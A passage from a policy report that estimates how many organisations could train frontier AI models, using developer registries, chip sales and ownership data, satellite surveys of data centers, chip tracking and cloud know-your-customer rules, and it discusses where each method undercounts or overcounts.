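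Reporting rules can also miss models that companies use only internally. The EU rules cover internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others in the EU or affects people's rights there. They exempt models developed and used solely for scientific research. A company that used a powerful model only to speed up its own research might not have to report it. The proposed US rule would have covered such a company because training the model triggered the duty to report, whether or not anyone else used it.

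State projects are even less likely to appear. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found state laboratories and government agencies in China's records, but those records cover only tools offered to the public. A secret military model would be missing from both, even if it were more capable than any commercial one, so civilian registries can't show how many such projects exist.

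Some developers that should report will not. When enforcement of the EU's separate rule on training-data summaries began in August 2026, AIAL found about a third of the expected summaries missing. The share may differ for the 10^25 FLOP rule, because notifying a regulator privately may be easier than publishing a summary.

Hadfield and colleagues argue that failing to register is informative, because most honest companies will register and officials can then look more closely at those that don't. This works only if officials have another way to find the unregistered companies. A ban on using unregistered models would help with companies that sell to businesses, since customers would ask for proof of registration, but it would do little about a developer with no customers. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal some hidden models.

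If a complete registry is secret, the regulator could know the exact number of developers while researchers and other governments still had to estimate it. Publishing only the total would help, but if the registry lists very few companies, even the total could reveal something about one of them.

### Burden and leaks

Reporting looks like a small burden for the largest developers, though companies may object that it takes time away from research. BIS expected its rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, roughly the working time of two and a half people. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, which is minor for a company that can afford a 10^26 FLOP training run.

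The objection is stronger at lower thresholds. A 10^25 FLOP run costs only about $16 million, so rules at that level will increasingly reach smaller companies without large legal departments. BIS intended to update its thresholds over time, which could limit the number of companies affected. But raising a threshold would also remove developers from the count without making their models any less dangerous.

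McKernon and colleagues prefer updates twice a year because they think quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers and add little useful information. That schedule is sensible for details that rarely change, but it may be too slow for tracking who has a dangerous ability, since open-weight models can catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks in about six months. Requiring prompt notice of new models and less frequent updates on everything else would mostly avoid this problem.

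Leaks are a more serious concern. A detailed registry would tell a thief where a developer keeps its computers and who has access to its models. Training methods could help competitors or less careful developers, and test results might show criminals how to misuse a model. Both proposals would keep the sensitive details confidential, and Hadfield and colleagues would also leave the weights and training data with the developers. These precautions reduce the damage from a leak but cannot prevent one.

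A registry meant only for counting would need much less information. For each developer, it could record the legal name, parent company, a rough range for training compute and the date of the latest large run. Most of this would be of little use to a thief. The registry would not need test results or security plans, which help regulators judge whether a model is safe.

Some developers may also fear that registration will lead to heavier regulation. McKernon and colleagues say they don't intend a registry as a "foot in the door" and recommend against attaching licenses or mandatory standards to it. But they also list policies that a registry could later support, including licensing, compulsory off switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. So the fear is reasonable, and it gives developers a motive to stay just below a threshold or delay reporting. A government could weaken that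 motive by legally limiting how it may use the data, though a later government could change the law.

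## Tracking chips and data centers

A registry works only if companies report themselves. But training a large model takes thousands of chips, which can be traced through chip designers' sales revenue and the data centers that power and cool them. An analyst can use this evidence to estimate how many chips were made, then how many were sold, who owns them, who uses them, and which actors could train a large model. The early estimates are fairly reliable, but the error grows with each later step.

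### From factory to data center

Chip designers don't consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are estimates. For Nvidia, the largest and best-documented seller, Epoch AI takes quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using what executives told investors, and divides each model's share by its average price. It assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for a common version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so every billion dollars of sales implies 24,000 to 30,000 chips.

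Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% lower than Huang's figure, but the combined total is within 3% of his.

Other designers are harder to track. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so Epoch AI calculates their number from Broadcom's revenue and an estimated price per chip. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei and is least confident in its figures for Amazon. For most of its chip estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom.

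The supply of parts offers another check on chip sales estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much advanced memory, logic and packaging the leading chip designers use. Sales estimates that implied more memory than the industry had produced would have to be wrong.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total chip sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents. Fewer were running, because chips still have to be built into servers, delivered and installed after they are sold. If that takes three months, about 16 million were in use at the end of 2025; if it takes six, about 12 million were. Epoch AI uses 16 million as its reference case. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks.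 But Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the hardware, so a six-month delay is also possible.

### A ceiling on the number of large training runs

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The number of chips in use therefore limits how many such runs could take place at once:

16 million ÷ 32,000 = 500

With the six-month delay, the limit is 375 runs. If every chip sold had been running, it would be 625. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, about 42 million H100 equivalents would be in use at the end of 2026, which would raise the limit to about 1,300 runs.

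The estimate of 32,000 chips per run is uncertain. It is based on training with 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI defines an H100 equivalent by its speed with 8-bit numbers, which is twice its 16-bit speed. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. If developers also reach 40% of peak speed with 8-bit numbers, a run needs only 16,000 chips, and 1,000 runs would have fit at the end of 2025. If they use 16-bit numbers and reach only 20% of peak speed, only 250 runs would have fit.

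Even the lowest of these limits is a poor guide to the number of actors. Enough chips for 500 training runs at once would allow about 2,000 a year, but public estimates put only three models above 10^26 FLOP. A few companies own most of the chips, and most chips are used for other work.

### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 25%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of all Chinese companies combined at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

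These shares are less certain than the sales totals. Nvidia says its largest cloud and internet customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the five companies using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what some of them spend on buildings and equipment. The evidence sometimes conflicts. One research firm estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips in 2024, but Meta had said at the start of that year that it planned to buy about 340,000.

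Concentrated ownership greatly lowers the maximum number of organizations that could have owned enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run. If five companies owned 71% of 16 million H100 equivalents, the remaining 29% was enough for at most 145 other owners with 32,000 each, making 150 in total. xAI's two data centers in Memphis held about 550,000 of the remaining chips, and CoreWeave probably owned more than xAI, which brings the maximum down to about 120. The true number must be much lower, because it is very unlikely that every other owner had exactly 32,000.

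The least-known chip owners are in the group that Epoch AI calls "Other". Epoch AI says the most important of these are probably neoclouds, newer and smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. There are at least dozens of neoclouds. The group also includes research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. It overlaps with projects backed by non-US governments, and those projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. A new developer could easily appear in this group unnoticed.

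The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five developers thought to have the most computing power. The last column shows how many 10^26 FLOP runs each developer could do if it used all its chips for training.

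| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Runs that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 54 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 49 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 37 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 31 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 19 |

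These five actors could fill 190 of the 500 places. The interval is narrowest for xAI because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centers. It is widest for Google DeepMind and Meta because their parent companies divide their chips among AI research, cloud customers and systems that choose advertisements and posts.

OpenAI's figure rests on better evidence, because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this, using the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling. OpenAI's spending gives a rough check. The $16 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 would pay for about 900,000 H100s running all year at $2 an hour each, which is plausible for a fleet that grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million over the year.

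The five developers used about 6 million of the 16 million H100 equivalents, and they used only part of that for training. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the other 10 million, but suggests that they run open-weight models and smaller companies' chatbots, generate images and video, recommend content, and support work in biology and robotics.

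The last step, estimating how many chip users are able to train these systems, has the weakest evidence. A company with 32,000 chips may lack the staff to train on them, or may have promised them to customers. Counting both owners and users would also count some chips twice. For example, Amazon owns a large data center in Indiana that Anthropic uses. Chip data therefore support a minimum of five actors, which had both the chips and the staff at the end of 2025, and a maximum of about 120, which owned enough chips. That maximum may be too low, because one owner can rent chips to several developers.

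### Finding data centers from above

Data centers provide evidence that doesn't depend on sales figures. Epoch AI finds them through news reports, company announcements and permits, then studies satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Repeated images also show when builders clear the land and finish each roof.

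Cooling equipment can be used to estimate how many chips a data center holds. The type of unit and the number and size of its fans indicate how much heat it can remove. Nearly all of that heat comes from the computers, so the cooling capacity roughly matches the electricity they use. Dividing that figure by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, gives the number of chips. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

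Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Permits help catch such errors. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs a permit that lists how many it has and how powerful they are. But plans change, and the largest sites increasingly have much less backup power than they use.

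Estimating computing capacity from electrical power adds more uncertainty, because chips differ in efficiency. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, uses more power for its computers than Colossus 2, at 1,037 megawatts against 946. But Epoch AI estimates its capacity at only 818,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 1.1 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million, so the figures differ by about a third even for one of the best-known sites.

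Coverage has improved quickly. When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By early December 2026, it covered 96 sites with an estimated 46%, though the 90% interval runs from 30% to 79%.

Surveys based mainly on public reports find much less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 systems from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of published models, and estimated that these made up only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Its coverage was better for systems that had trained very large models, but it still included only about half of those behind the 25 largest known training runs.

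Small sites are the main gap in the satellite survey. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many data centers below 100 megawatts. A cluster of 32,000 H100 equivalents, large enough for a 10^26 FLOP run, would need only about 27 megawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency or about 41 at New Carlisle's, so it is among the sites the survey is most likely to miss.

Satellite images also can't show who uses a data center, and the contracts are often secret. Outsiders may have trouble repeating the analysis too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies.

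### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register would track individual chips instead of buildings. Yonadav Shavit set out an early design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Governments would track advanced chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly build up a large number. Software built into each chip would occasionally record the model weights held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep evidence of how they had trained each model, and inspectors could check whether that training would have produced the recorded weights.

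Inspectors would not have to examine many chips. Suppose 16 million are on the register and a secret training run used 32,000 of them, or one in 500. If a check of any of those chips would expose the run, a random sample of 1,500 would find it 95% of the time:

1 − (1 − 1/500)^1,500 ≈ 0.95

The calculation fails if the secret run used chips that were never on the register. Shavit's full design also needs new software on the chips and access for inspectors in every country with many such chips. Counting actors would require only a much simpler register that lists who owns each chip. This would show how many organizations have more than 32,000 chips, without inspecting any model weights.

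Such a list goes out of date when someone moves or sells a chip without reporting it. One way to catch this is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore this fast can't be in China, which is well over 1,500 kilometers away.

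A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Slow networks are a bigger practical problem, because they make a chip seem farther away than it is. The location check would also fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and used it on a machine where the chip is supposed to be. A chip that stops answering might be in China or switched off, so inspectors would still have to visit some sites.

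### The American bills and Nvidia's software

The US Congress is considering a limited version of these ideas in the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have illegally gone to countries such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as possible methods.

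The article also describes a disagreement over whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could do it. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

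*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would allow "periodic" inspections, which could give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. It would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the first criticism is sound, because the sampling calculation above works only if owners can't predict which chips inspectors will choose.

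On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other two bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the second would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. None of the three had become law by December 4, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

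Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on November 30 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. If Nvidia or the government shares the results, they could help identify some of the owners that Epoch AI groups under "Other".

Both measures apply to chips outside the United States, so neither would produce a worldwide register. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power has ended up inside the country since 2022. The measures would help detect smuggling but would add little to what is known about American developers.

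### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and would be enough for 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China combines two approaches. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing or been sent to China, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia had counted in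 Megaspeed's data centers. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI adjusts for this, assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and gets 530,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The other approach starts with sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles in a year (somewhere between about 200 and 12,000), then adds chips that bypass the open market. This gives a median of 700,000 chips and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

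| Source | Period | Median (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement in this table is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Epoch AI based its second approach on the same work. Epoch AI's combined interval is also narrower than the interval from either of its two approaches, partly because it averaged them. The wider range of 180,000 to 2.3 million may better reflect the uncertainty.

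Smuggling changes who has the chips but does not raise the worldwide ceiling, since Nvidia's sales already include them. Adding the median smuggling estimate to China's recorded share of just over 5% brings the country to 8% or 9% of the world total. Another Epoch AI estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production, puts about 10% of AI computing power in China. The two figures are reasonably close, although the first is based on who owns the chips and the second on where they are located.

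Most of the smuggling orders journalists have described are too small for a 10^26 FLOP run. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, so a single order for about 2,000 could equip a serious developer.

Chinese-made chips are also hard to count. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated chip speed, though its chips may perform worse in practice. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to China as a whole rather than to individual companies, so its data can't show how many Chinese actors have large clusters. Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has the equivalent of roughly 80,000 to 105,000 H100s, which is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity and enough for two or three 10^26 FLOP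 runs. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of them.

### Training across many sites

A developer can train a model on chips spread across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections after every step, which requires very fast connections. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. This cut communication about 500-fold in the original experiments.

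Training runs over the public internet are still much smaller than frontier runs. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, a model from early 2026 with 72 billion weights, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but about a thousandth of Grok 4's total.

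Large companies can go much further in splitting training across data centers because they own the sites and can pay for fast private connections. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models already described training this way. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if past growth continues, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect companies to divide training among several locations because so much power is hard to get in one place.

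A company that spreads a training run across ten sites is still one actor, but it is harder to find. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center, so it would list more distant sites used in the same run separately, if it found them at all.

### Hiding a data center

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect secret training runs and data centers. Some methods, such as satellite images, monitoring of energy use, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, need no cooperation from the country under suspicion. Others require inspections or special features in the chips. The paper also describes how each method might be evaded, which is a good reason to use several at once.

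Some data centers are hard to recognize even when nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Epoch AI's accuracy checks use commercial sites with permits and public announcements, so they are weak evidence of how often it would find a site a government built underground or inside a factory.

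Splitting the chips among many sites would make them easier to hide. An actor could put 32,000 H100s in 32 buildings with 1,000 each. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Pilz and colleagues report for xAI's first Colossus, each building would need only 1.5 megawatts, too little to stand out in a satellite survey. The run would probably be slower and harder to manage than at a single site, and the actor would need staff or contractors in all 32 places, any of whom might talk. The actor would still have to buy or rent 32,000 chips, so the records of chip sellers and cloud companies are more likely to reveal the run than satellite images of the buildings.

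## Identifying the customers of cloud providers

A list of chip owners would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, and MiniMax, which rented all the computing power for its research. It would instead show Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud companies, each with many customers. The cloud companies know the name on each account and how the customer pays. They also know how many chips the customer has used and for how long, because they bill by the hour.

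A government could use these records to count the customers whose computing use passes a threshold. Each provider would verify who its customers are, find out who owns or controls them, and track their total use. It would report any customer that passed the threshold, and officials would count reported customers with the same owner as one.

### A design borrowed from banking

Banks have to check who their customers are so that governments can trace laundered money. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before supplying advanced computing power.

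The check would apply only to customers approaching a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which was more than 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, and a provider can see the hours in its billing records.

The provider doesn't know what share of peak speed the customer gets. At 20% of peak speed, 7 million chip-hours would produce only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A cautious regulator could assume full speed, in which case 2.8 million chip-hours would trigger the check.

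The provider would then collect the customer's company name, proof of incorporation, address, tax number and directors' names. It would also identify each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. It would check the answers against government registers, ask what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet its chips to.

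Ownership is the most useful of these details for a count, because it can show that two customers are the same actor. If High-Flyer and DeepSeek had both rented chips, checks on both would probably have led to Liang Wenfeng. The 25% test is less useful for a company with five equal owners. The provider would then have to work out who controls the company, which takes more judgment.

Under this design, providers would report only customers that fit a high-risk profile. Warning signs would include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than the most advanced models need. A census would require a small change to the design so that providers report every customer above the threshold, or at least the number of them.

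Egan and Heim expected their threshold to cover only a handful of models at first. By late 2026, roughly 16 to 28 developers had probably trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and public databases already list at least 12 of these developers. Customer records would mainly help by revealing renters that have never announced a model. They would not have revealed High-Flyer before 2023, because it owned its chips. Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme could later cover companies that use their own machines, which would close this gap.

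The scheme is also designed for developers. Someone who rents a server with eight H100s to run or fine-tune an open-weight model could perform at most about 10^23 FLOP in a year at 40% of peak speed. That is a hundredth of the 10^25 threshold. A threshold low enough to include that person would also cover a huge number of ordinary businesses.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can't tell from chip-hours alone whether a customer is training a large model or running one for millions of users, because both can keep thousands of chips busy. Egan and Heim suggest also looking at the type of cluster and how its chips are connected, which the customer normally specifies when ordering. Training usually needs very fast links between all the chips and keeps them under a steady load for weeks. A service that answers users' questions can run on many separate groups of chips, and its load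 rises and falls during the day.

Providers can see these clues without reading the customer's code or data. Some sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible even for them to read the data. Providers can also ask customers about their plans, but they have trouble checking the answers.

SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud companies, similarly says that providers can normally see how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure, but not what the customer's model can do or how the customer trained it. Customer records could therefore show how many customers rented enough computing power for a large training run. Some of them will have used it to run a chatbot service or do drug research instead, so this count would be an upper limit on the number of developers who rented that much computing power.

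### The American proposal of January 2024

The US government proposed its own version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which combined two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks on foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's order of October 2023 added reports on large training runs and extended the identity checks to foreign companies that resell American providers' computing.

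Providers would have had to ask every new customer for a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the provider would not have had to do anything more. Otherwise, it would have had to verify their identities, using a method of its choice, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

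Once a year, each provider would have told BIS how many customers it had, which foreign resellers it used, and how many foreign accounts it could not verify. The total number of customers would be of little use for counting AI developers, because someone renting one small server for a website would count the same as a developer renting 30,000 chips.

The reports on training runs would have been much more useful. A provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer and its owners and given the expected dates of the run, the estimated number of operations and the type of chip. It would also have described the customer's protections for its model weights and any thefts of weights in the previous four years. The proposal left the technical definition of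 such a model to later rules, so nobody could calculate how many customers it would cover. These reports would not have covered American customers, though BIS proposed a separate reporting rule for American developers that September.

BIS estimated how many American companies would have to check their customers, and its tables give the number of new accounts each company would check. The fourth row here is the product of these two numbers.

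| Estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| US providers and resellers covered | 25 | 1,837 |
| Of these, companies that would need to set up checks | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check per company each year | 100 | 1,000 |
| New accounts to check each year in total | 2,000 | 1.8 million |
| Yearly cost to all companies | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

For the low figure of 25, BIS counted only a core group of providers it had identified and assumed that no American resellers exist. For the high figure, it added all 1,812 companies that the Census Bureau had classified as telecommunications resellers in 2020. BIS acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell cloud computing, but it had no data on how many do, so the high figure is an upper limit and the true number could be far lower.

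The highest estimate of accounts is about 900 times the lowest, an even wider range. The low estimate looks much too low. BIS thought that four large providers dominated the market, and each of them must gain far more than 100 foreign customers a year. The high estimate assumes that 1,837 companies, nearly all with fewer than 500 employees, would each gain 1,000. Neither estimate separates out the customers who rent AI chips.

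BIS gave no estimate for foreign resellers. It guessed that roughly half of American providers had at least one, but the providers treat their reseller agreements as confidential. BIS expected to learn more once the providers began reporting, so a government may have to pass a rule before it can find out how many organizations the rule affects.

The public comment period ended on April 29, 2024, and BIS never issued a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the training-run reports lost their original basis. The identity checks came from an earlier Trump order, so a future version of the rule could still include them.

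### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The next American rule on cloud customers had the narrower purpose of stopping Chinese companies from renting chips they can't legally import. For years such rentals were legal. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014.

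BIS changed course with an interim final rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, before the agency had considered public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a company to get a license to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows that they will go into a data center supplying "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000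 units of total processing performance (TPP).

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

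12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

By the earlier conversion, 760 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days:

760 chips × 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP per chip ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Renting them for that long would cost about $3.9 million at the March 2026 price. The threshold is far below the 32,000 chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP run, so any Chinese company renting enough chips in one place to train a frontier model would far exceed it. But it limits only how many chips a customer uses at once, not for how long. A customer that stayed just below it could match DeepSeek V3's 4 × 10^24 FLOP in about five months and reach nearly 10^25 in a year.

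The rule counts data centers together if they are linked to share work as one system, so operators can't avoid the threshold just by spreading chips among several buildings. It also applies when an operator that bought chips for other customers later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centers already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

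It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster refers to the computing power supplied to "companies" from the listed countries, while Wiley's summary refers to "an entity". If BIS adds up the customers' computing power, ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each would put a data center above the threshold, although none of them could train a large model quickly. A data center could then need a license without having a large developer among its customers.

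### The records the rule creates

BIS should learn from license applications which data centers serve large Chinese customers, and probably who those customers are. Chip sellers and data center operators will also have reason to find out where their customers' parent companies are based, since whether they need a license depends on what they know.

The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). These reports could improve the record of who owns chips in the five countries, but they need not identify who rents the chips.

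None of this gives a complete count of customers. An American, Indian or French company can rent any number of chips without appearing in the license records, because the rule covers only customers from the listed countries. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It applies to the movement of chips outside the United States, so it may not cover a Chinese company that rents from a data center in the United States. Some operators will turn Chinese customers away instead of applying for a license, which leaves no record of those customers. The government normally keeps export license applications confidential, so outside researchers may never see the names.

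In an earlier rule, issued in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, is that the buyer uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The buyer would hold the customer records, so the US government is unlikely to get a total number of customers from them.

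### Whom customer records miss

Even a general rule that covered all customers would make mistakes, and some would raise the count while others lowered it.

| Situation | What the provider's records show | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| A reseller supplies many customers | One customer, the reseller | Too low |
| One owner uses several shell companies | Several small customers | Too high, or zero if each stays below the threshold |
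| A customer divides its use among providers | A small customer at each provider | Usually zero |
| A customer uses a cloud outside the law's reach | Nothing | Too low |
| Someone uses stolen login details | The legitimate account holder | The wrong actor |

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers have split their deposits to avoid the report, which is now a crime. Egan and Heim expect some AI developers to split their computing among cloud providers for the same reason. This would be harder than splitting deposits, because training works best on one tightly connected cluster. But a developer could train for some weeks at one provider and continue at another, and each provider would see only its own part of the total.

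Providers could compare records to catch customers who divide their use among several of them, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed. If every provider reported to one agency, the agency could match the records itself, though it would need reports on use below the threshold to notice these customers.

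Stolen login details probably matter much less for training models than for running them. Renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $16 million, and few account holders would overlook a bill of that size. They are much more likely to miss a thief who uses eight chips for a weekend to run a model.

Cloud providers outside the law's reach are likely to cause a larger error. The five biggest owners of AI chips are all American and hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, so a US rule could cover most of the rental market. But the 2024 proposal did not count American providers' foreign subsidiaries as US providers. It would also have missed Chinese providers, some of which may use smuggled chips.

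According to Egan and Heim, regulators did little to enforce American reporting requirements for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A cloud reporting rule could similarly produce a count that is much too low in its first years, followed by a jump that reflects better compliance more than new developers.

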